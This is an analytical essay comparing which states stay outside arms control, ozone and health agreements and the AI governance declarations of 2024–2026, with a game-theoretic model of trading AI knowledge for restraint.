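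India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have left India without nuclear weapons while China kept its own. Pakistan stayed out because India did. Israel had probably built its first nuclear weapons by the time the treaty opened for signature in 1968, though it has never admitted to having any. None of the three can join without giving up these weapons, because the treaty recognises only the original five as nuclear powers. South Sudan has no nuclear programme to protect. It became independent in 2011 and fell into civil war two years later, so a shortage of officials to deal with treaties seems the most likely reason it has not joined.

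Staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty held back India's nuclear energy programme. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group's rules barred sales of reactors and fuel to any country that did not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, except the five recognised nuclear powers. Indian engineers carried on alone with small reactors based on the Canadian design. India had opened its first nuclear power station in 1969, nine years before South Korea, but by 2008 South Korea had about 18 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and India had about four. South Korea was also much richer, so the embargo explains only part of that difference. The embargo's effect on India's fuel supply is clearer,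 since a shortage of uranium kept Indian reactors running at about half their capacity in 2008.

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against supplying states that don't open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. In return, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and tighten its export controls. India could then buy uranium from Kazakhstan, Canada and others, but the exemption restored less nuclear trade than supporters had hoped. A 2010 Indian law that made suppliers liable for accidents deterred American and French reactor companies, and China has opposed India's admission to the group. Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs, and that other governments would learn that a state could refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, build weapons and still regain nuclear trade.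 Both objections have some force, although inspectors can now visit reactors that were closed to them.

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, India, Pakistan and Israel had about 440 nuclear warheads between them at the start of 2025, less than 4 per cent of the world's total. Their share of the danger is larger, because India and Pakistan keep fighting each other. They fought a small war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and attacked each other with missiles and drones in May 2025.

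Pakistan also spread the technology to other countries. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company that helped develop enrichment centrifuges. He took the designs home, and Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuges, parts or plans to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and it gave Libya a design for a warhead. In October 2003 American and European officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

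This is the clearest case of an outsider adding to a shared danger, but the network could not have worked without treaty members. The designs came from the Netherlands and many of the parts from workshops in Europe and Malaysia, and all three customers were members when they first dealt with Khan. If Pakistan had joined, it would have had to open its enrichment plant to inspectors, who might have noticed that equipment was leaving the country. But Iran hid its own enrichment work from inspectors for about 18 years while it was a member.

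Other outsiders joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when their security or their government changed. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining in 1991, when Cuban troops were leaving Angola and white minority rule was ending. Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after civilians had replaced their military governments. Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet warheads, joined in 1994 in return for reactor fuel, money and assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia has invaded it twice since, so the next government that considers disarming will be harder to persuade with such assurances.

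### Chemical weapons

Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has required every member to destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It had 193 members in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Arms Control Association lists four states outside it. Israel has signed but not ratified, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

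Egypt links its refusal to join the chemical weapons treaty to Israel's nuclear weapons. The Trench, a disarmament blog, reported in 2015 that North Korea had no diplomatic contact with the treaty's organisation. In IPS's *Chemical Arms Treaty Holdouts Include Volatile Syria* (2012), Hart, a researcher at the Stockholm institute, suggested that South Sudan and Somalia had more pressing priorities. Somalia joined the following year, which fits his explanation.

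Members may not trade freely in dangerous chemicals with outsiders. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe three lists of chemicals with different rules:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Members may supply them only to other members, in small amounts and for purposes such as medical research.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into textile dyeing but can also make mustard gas. Members have not been allowed to trade these with outsiders since April 2000.
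- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Members may sell them to an outsider that certifies who will use them and for what.

Rautenbach and Kumar, who worked for the OPCW, credit these rules with encouraging states to join, but they don't test this claim. The best evidence comes from the United States, where the chemical industry warned that staying out would put about $600 million of exports a year at risk. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. The rules matter much less to a country that exports few chemicals, and trade in Schedule 3 chemicals, which an outsider would be hurt most by losing, is still legal. Egypt and Israel have stayed out despite more than 25 years of restrictions.

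Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention because it feared air strikes, which the United States had threatened after a suspected sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in a Damascus suburb in August 2013. It joined under American and Russian pressure, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). All the declared chemicals that Syria shipped abroad in 2014 have since been destroyed, along with 27 declared production plants, the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports.

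But Syria had not declared everything, and it kept using chemical weapons. Investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the village of Latamenah in 2017. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had lost its vote before. Inspectors had begun to find gaps in Syria's declaration in 2014, but they could not force the government to fill them. They raised 26 problems, of which only seven had been resolved by May 2026. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others.

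The change of government did more than the suspension to get Syria to cooperate. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in and handed over boxes of documents, and in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The 2021 decision required Syria to declare all its weapons and settle every open question before it got its vote back, which it still had not done. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), members therefore let the organisation's council decide whether to restore Syria's rights based on progress so far, and stated that this set no precedent. The council restored them by consensus in July 2026, DW reported. Members had relaxed their own rule, but continuing to punish the new government for Assad's conduct would have given it less reason to keep cooperating.

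Members face other accusations too. In FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention, citing poisonings with the nerve agent Novichok and the use of riot-control chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies the accusations. North Korea, which has not joined the convention, is widely blamed for the 2017 murder of its ruler's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at a Malaysian airport. Although four states were still outside the convention in July 2023, members had by then destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

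### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspections. It has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed.

The dues are too small to explain why eight states remain outside the Biological Weapons Convention. Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia would each owe an estimated $21 as members, Israel would owe $11,922, and all eight together would owe about $17,500. Members must also pass laws and name officials to carry them out, which is harder for a government like Haiti's that barely controls its capital. Egypt and Israel probably stay out for the same regional reasons that keep them out of the chemical convention. Membership is still growing slowly.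 Comoros joined in February 2025 and Kiribati later that year, after the UN and richer members had offered legal help and training for years.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation like the OPCW, and its secretariat has four posts (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). Members are supposed to report every year on their high-security laboratories and biodefence work, but the most that have done so in any year is 113, or about 60 per cent. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation (Arms Control Association, *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*). In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose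 companies' secrets. A working group has been discussing verification again since 2023, but it can adopt recommendations only by consensus.

The Soviet Union, one of the three states entrusted with the treaty documents, along with the United States and Britain, committed the worst known violation of the convention. Within about two years of signing, it set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who developed antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax and produced smallpox virus by the tonne. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not check. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in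 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

A technological lag helped to start the Soviet programme. Soviet biology had not recovered from Lysenko's campaign against genetics. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov won support by telling the leadership that the West was far ahead in molecular biology and that the new methods could produce weapons. Military money then paid for research that civilian science could not afford. So a state that was behind in a technology did create a catastrophic risk, as the two-part claim predicts, but it was a member of the agreement meant to prevent that risk. No state outside the convention is known to have built a comparable programme.

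### The ozone layer

Every state has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol reached universal membership in 2009 and now has 198 parties, including the European Union. Economists disagree about why every state joined.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them by 1993. Members later banned imports from non-parties of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that the threat of these restrictions was decisive because members had good reason to carry it out. Closing their markets would keep factories from moving to non-parties as members gave up CFCs. As more states joined, those still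 outside had fewer customers left and lost more by staying out. Members rarely had to use the ban, as one would expect if the threat worked, but this also makes its effect hard to measure.

The other inducement was help for poorer countries. They got an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay the cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India had said that they would not join without help. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and the members promised to add $40 million when each of the two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

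A more sceptical view is that most of the cuts would have happened anyway. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing out CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion. It put the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if the world joined in. Even acting alone, the United States stood to gain more than 60 times what it spent, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) that countries' cuts in the late 1980s, before the protocol's limits took effect, fitted a model in which each country acted in its own interest.

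These explanations seem to apply to different countries. Self-interest can account for the early cuts in rich states, but not for poorer states' decisions to join. The threat to trade mattered most to exporters. Taiwan could not join the protocol or draw on its fund, but it phased out CFCs anyway to protect its electronics exports. India made CFCs largely for its own use, so a trade ban threatened it less, and it joined after being promised money. Cheap substitutes helped everywhere, because threats and subsidies would have worked less well if refrigeration had become unaffordable.

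Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects it, occurred in a member country. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Researchers could detect the emissions without entering China because CFC-11 drifts to monitoring stations abroad. The same method would not detect a laboratory growing anthrax, which releases nothing that can be measured from another country.

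### Infectious disease

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because every country had to eliminate the disease. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign, smallpox was still endemic in about 30 countries and killed some 2 million people a year. Teams searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one to stop the virus from spreading. Countries already free of smallpox helped to pay for the campaign, because they could not safely stop vaccinating at home until every other country had eliminated the disease. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

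In the eradication of smallpox, WHO membership mattered less than what a country did against the disease. The government in Taiwan held China's seat until the early 1970s, which kept Communist China out, but Communist China had already eliminated smallpox by the early 1960s through mass vaccination. Its exclusion caused trouble mainly at the end, when the commission that certified eradication needed evidence that the virus was gone. The Soviet Union walked out of WHO in 1949, returned in the late 1950s, and proposed the global campaign against smallpox in 1958. It then donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, though its military later turned the virus into a weapon.

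The United States, which had been WHO's largest donor, has now left as well. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, complaining about WHO's handling of Covid-19 and the size of American contributions, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and much of the loss falls on programmes in poor countries. The United States still leads in much of medical research, and leaving WHO will not soon change that. But it could learn of foreign outbreaks later than before if other governments share less information with it directly.

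The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 without American participation, has no parties. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains. They missed their May 2026 deadline. After another round of negotiations in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

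The dispute is about what poorer countries get for the samples and genetic data they supply. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Nobody could then tell which company had used a sequence, or hold it to a promise of vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. Four years later WHO members agreed that companies using flu samples from its network would give something in return, such as vaccines or money. Indonesia withheld cooperation because it was far behind in making vaccines, but the countries that led in making them needed its samples, which gave it more influence than its technology alone would have.

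### Did staying out make states fall behind?

| Agreement | Outsiders in late 2026 | Did staying out hold them back? | Outsiders' effect on the shared risk | What brought others in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan; North Korea withdrew | India in nuclear power, because exporters cut it off | Large: new arsenals and the Khan network | Better security, new governments, aid |
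| Chemical Weapons Convention | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | Little sign of it | Small next to violations by Syria, a member | Export interests; for Syria, the threat of force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia, Syria | No sign of it | None known on the scale of the Soviet programme | Legal help and training |
| Montreal Protocol | None | No long-term outsiders to judge by | Small, since all joined | Self-interest, trade limits, money |
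| WHO | United States, among others | Too early to tell | Less money and possibly slower warnings | For the Soviet Union, a change of policy after Stalin |

Twelve states are outside at least one of the three weapons treaties. Israel is the only one outside all three, the only rich country among the twelve, and one of the world's most technologically advanced. The other eleven are poorer, but this does little to show that refusal leads to backwardness, because most were poor before they had a treaty to refuse, and joining has not made similar countries rich. Niger ratified the biological convention in 1972 and is about as poor as its neighbour Chad, which never signed. As with Laos and the AI initiatives, poverty probably helps explain why Chad, Haiti and Somalia are outside, as does war.

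Staying out of an agreement clearly slowed a country's technology only in the nuclear case, where members caused the lag on purpose by withholding goods. The lag was limited to those goods. India tested five more nuclear devices in 1998 despite the embargo, and it put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 while it was still short of reactors.

Only members can violate a treaty, so counting violations understates how much outsiders add to the shared risk. Pakistan's bombs do not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a much smaller secret weapons programme in a non-nuclear member state would. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Of the 186 states that joined as non-nuclear members, only North Korea has gone on to build them. This comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect, since the three stayed out largely because they wanted the bomb, and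 most of the 186 never did.

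## Who is outside the agreements on AI

Agreements on AI are younger and weaker than those on weapons, ozone and disease. Only one is a treaty, and most of the others are political declarations, which a government can ignore without breaking any law. The table shows the position in December 2026, using the latest counts from governments and news outlets.

| Agreement or body | Date | Taking part | Notable outsiders | Legal force |
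|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened September 2024 | Ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU; others since | China | Binding on those that ratify |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain | Political declaration |
| A Coruña text on military AI | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states at the summit; 45 later | United States, China | Political declaration |
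| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Neither leader | Political declaration |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members appointed February 2026 | 117 states voted for the appointments | United States and Paraguay voted against | Advisory |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Open to all UN members | Taiwan, which has no UN seat | Discussion only |
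| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 states | United States | Agreement to set up an organisation |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China | Political declaration |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies by the next day | United States, China | Political declaration |
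| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | Ten states | China | Political declaration |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | United States, China | All other states | Informal commitments |

### The treaty and the broad declarations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced a treaty on AI. It requires parties to make sure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party can decide how to deal with private companies, and the treaty does not cover national defence or limit how capable a model may be. The United States signed it under President Biden, but it binds only states that ratify it. China took no part in the negotiations and can join only if every party agrees to invite it, so its absence is not evidence that it would refuse.

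The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit statement of February 2025, but for different reasons. Vice President Vance objected to heavy regulation. The British government said the text had too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, so it wanted a more demanding text in at least some respects.

The A Coruña text asks more of states than the New Delhi declaration, which both leaders endorsed. Asia Financial describes 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Governments would also share information about their oversight of military AI where national security allows. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding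 text. Several people at the summit said that tension between the United States and its European allies had also made some governments hesitate to sign anything jointly. If they were right, some of the 50 states that held back in February did so for reasons that had little to do with AI.

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and its dialogue in August 2025 without a vote. The United States let the resolution pass, but a month later its representative told the Security Council that the country rejected global governance of AI, and in February 2026 it voted against the panel's members. The panel still published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. Secretary-General Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies to work with the panel (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). It may need their help because much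 of the information it wants about frontier models is in the private records of American and Chinese companies.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control on the same day as the panel's brief. The list on the Finnish president's website has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories want UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text neither defines those thresholds nor sets up the institution, and that Britain, France, the United States and China were not on the list.

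Seven weeks later France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification.

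OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments. The companies promised to disclose the known risks of their models and to build in ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but that the US government, Google and Meta did not sign. No Chinese company is on either government's list.

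The United States is outside the Paris Call, but some of its leading AI developers are inside. The American refusal is therefore less damaging than it would appear from a list of signatory states, since the companies run the models and could carry out most of the Call's promises without their government. But nobody can force them to. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told reporters that it lacks teeth. A company that found a shutdown mechanism too much of a hindrance in a race with Google could drop it with no penalty beyond embarrassment.

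### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has put more effort into agreements about who supplies AI's chips, minerals and energy, such as Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, eight countries came to the first summit, and the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands left without signing. The group had grown to 24 signatories by summer 2026.

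Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, according to the State Department release reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026): the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Some reports counted nine. One of these, InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), relied on a Financial Times list that left out Singapore. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

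The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies (including knowledge and software as well as machines) and the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains need. They will cooperate against theft and smuggling and set up five working groups, one on security and resilience. The agreement is mainly about controlling who gets AI technology, and it does not restrict what the signatories themselves may build. The State Department has said that Pax Silica does not aim to isolate any country, but China evidently disagrees. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groups.

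### What the United States and China have agreed with each other

In late September, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November the incident channel was still not working, and VOA, citing Reuters, wrote that the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

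Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers far more decisions but seems to require less in each, since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is still "involved". It would also be very hard to check, because a missile looks the same from the outside whether a person or a computer chose its target.

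On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account was also general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control.

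The meeting therefore produced a principle about military decisions and a promise of more to come, but not a safety agreement with limits. Even this is notable, because only a day earlier Trump had told the Asia-Pacific leaders that he would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI. He seems willing to discuss restraint with China, but not with everyone at once.

### Why the leaders stay out

The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, by the figures Tanner and colleagues cite, and in a deal between only those two, each would have just one rival to monitor. The 24 countries that signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call together have at most the remaining tenth. If only frontier systems can escape human control, a limit that both countries kept would reduce that danger more than a declaration signed by every other country.

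But two countries negotiating alone have little reason to count the harm to others. In the earlier example, a project brings one state a gain of 1 and every UN member an expected loss of *r*. A state acting alone would stop the project once *r* passed 1. If the United States and China bargained well and took full account of each other's losses, they would stop it once *r* passed 1/2. If the 24 signatories joined them and had some means of making their losses count, the threshold would fall to 1/26. It should be 1/193, which counts the losses of every UN member, so the two-country threshold is still almost 100 times too high.

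Trump refuses wider agreements on the grounds that regulation would slow American innovation and help China take the lead, KJZZ notes. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, he acknowledges that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. He objects to other countries having a say in how the United States manages them.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves when their adversaries do not. His description fits an assurance game just as well, because in both games the worst result for a state is to be the only one that holds back. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if the Netherlands would still want fewer restrictions on itself when it was sure that Russia and China had accepted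 them, and Brekelmans did not say whether it would.

Some of the A Coruña principles fit neither game. An army that tests its weapons and keeps a clear chain of command is less likely to hit its own soldiers, so it benefits from doing both no matter what its enemies do. Ukraine signed the text while at war with Russia, which suggests that its government did not expect the principles to weaken it on the battlefield. The prisoner's dilemma better explains the absence of stricter rules, such as a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, because following such rules might cause an army to lose a battle.

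The leading AI countries also have domestic rules that resemble the international ones they refuse to sign. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) finds the same four worries in many countries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. In June 2026, Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release. Chinese standards also point towards testing before release. South Korea and China give special attention to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ or more computing operations.

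This overlap makes an agreement on testing and reporting look achievable, but the commentary is promoting a proposal for such an agreement. It also describes shared worries and procedures, not limits that governments accept. A government can test a model, find it dangerous and still release it if a rival is about to release something similar.

### Middle powers and absent states

Most states are outside these agreements without having made any public decision, although refusal by the two leading AI states gets most of the attention. The 24 countries that signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call include three in Africa (Kenya, Sierra Leone and South Africa) and none in Latin America or South Asia. Apart from the two leaders, 167 UN members have signed neither. Nobody has published a list of the states the organisers approached, so we can't tell how many of the 167 refused.

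Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht argued in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026 that most countries would be left behind in AI. American decisions later that year supported their argument. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, Global Times reported. Countries short of computing power can therefore no longer safely rely on renting it abroad. Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. If he carries this out, it will affect even countries friendly to the United States, such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which had signed the San Francisco Declaration that same week.

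The main evidence against Winter-Levy and Leicht is how fast models now spread. Any country can download open-weight models that are only months behind the best, and history suggests that a country can become rich by using other people's inventions well. Winter-Levy and Leicht are probably right about the ability to build frontier models and about control over computing power. They may be wrong about everyday use, which will depend more on electricity, skills and whether firms find the models useful.

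Middle powers are countries, such as Canada, Germany, India and Japan, with enough money, scientists or important industries to matter in AI but too few resources to lead it. Most of these countries are trying more than one way to avoid being left behind.

Countries that side with the United States can gain a place in its supply chains. The United Arab Emirates, which attended the first Pax Silica summit without signing, was among the signatories in San Francisco. The risk for these countries is that the United States could change what it is willing to share.

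**Accepting help from China** may be cheaper. In July 2026 Xi offered to help developing countries build up their AI, and he has since proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A country could keep using a downloaded model if relations worsened, but whoever runs a cloud platform can switch it off, so replacing an American cloud with a Chinese one would not make a country more independent.

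India and the United Arab Emirates have chosen to deal with both sides, belonging to BRICS while also signing the San Francisco Declaration. This works as long as neither side's leader demands exclusive loyalty. Rules against passing on sensitive technology could make it harder, because each leader will worry about what its partners share with the other.

Building computing capacity at home protects a country against being cut off, but it costs more than renting. Suppose a country can rent computing power for 100 a year or provide the same amount at home for 160. If losing access would do 500 worth of damage, home capacity is worth the extra 60 once the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 12 per cent. If the damage would be only 50, home capacity is never worth the extra 60. A middle power would therefore do best to keep enough capacity for hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces and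 rent the rest, though it would still need foreign chips.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together if they wanted a say. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. He later signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

Signing agreements will not by itself move the leading countries, but some middle powers control supplies that those countries need. Helberg said that the know-how to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries, InternetUA reports. The Netherlands makes the machines, South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals. If these countries made supplies conditional on testing or inspection, the United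 States would have a reason to listen. So far they have used this power mostly against China and at Washington's request. Using it against the United States would be risky because they depend on American military protection, which may be why none has openly threatened to.

### Refusal, exclusion and lag in AI

The record on AI agreements is evidence against the claim that non-cooperating states fall behind in technology. The United States has refused more of these agreements than any other major state, and it leads in the technology. If there is a causal link, leading probably makes a state more likely to refuse, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument implies. Britain's record also suggests that signing has little to do with technological position. It refused Macron's statement in 2025 and signed his next one 21 months later, and both times it had strong researchers but no company level with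 the American leaders.

A country could fall behind by being outside the supply agreements, which may decide who gets chips, machines and data centres. Staying outside the safety agreements does not deprive a country of any important technology. Exclusion from Pax Silica could slow a country down as India's nuclear industry was slowed after 1974, though India is inside Pax Silica. Such a lag would come from being excluded from supplies, and would not show that refusing a safety agreement had harmed the country.

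Technological lag harms early warning more than it harms coordination on frontier AI, which has bigger obstacles. If all 167 other states signed both calls tomorrow, no American or Chinese model would face a new limit. But the Paris Call promises rapid alerts about serious AI incidents. These alerts work only if someone notices an incident and someone else can respond, and few low-income countries have teams trained to do that.

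## Ways to bring outsiders in or limit the harm they can do

Members of a safety agreement can make joining more attractive to outsiders or limit what outsiders can do. They can share technology, share only safety methods, penalise states that stay out, or deny them equipment. Each option works on only some outsiders, because a state that lacks specialists needs something different from a state that fears losing a race.

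### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with nuclear energy to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, ask whether a leader in AI could strike a similar bargain with a laggard. In their model, two states build up knowledge one discovery at a time. Each round goes as follows:

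1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
2. A discovery that neither state has made before may turn out to be the decisive breakthrough. If so, the race ends, and from then on the winner gains and the loser pays in every round.
3. The state that is ahead can give the other some of its knowledge. It has already tested this knowledge, so the other state can use it without risking an accident.

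Ordinary discoveries are also valuable, and a discovery is worth twice as much to a state if the other state doesn't have it.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without doing the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

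Whether both states keep to the bargain depends on the gap. In Stafford and Trager's main example, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery each round, and each new discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. Winning brings 1 a round and losing costs 4. The bargain holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries. Solving the model with these numbers shows how strong each state's temptation is:

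| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's gain from racing | Leader's gain from keeping a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | −3.3 |
| 2 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −5.8 | 0.5 |

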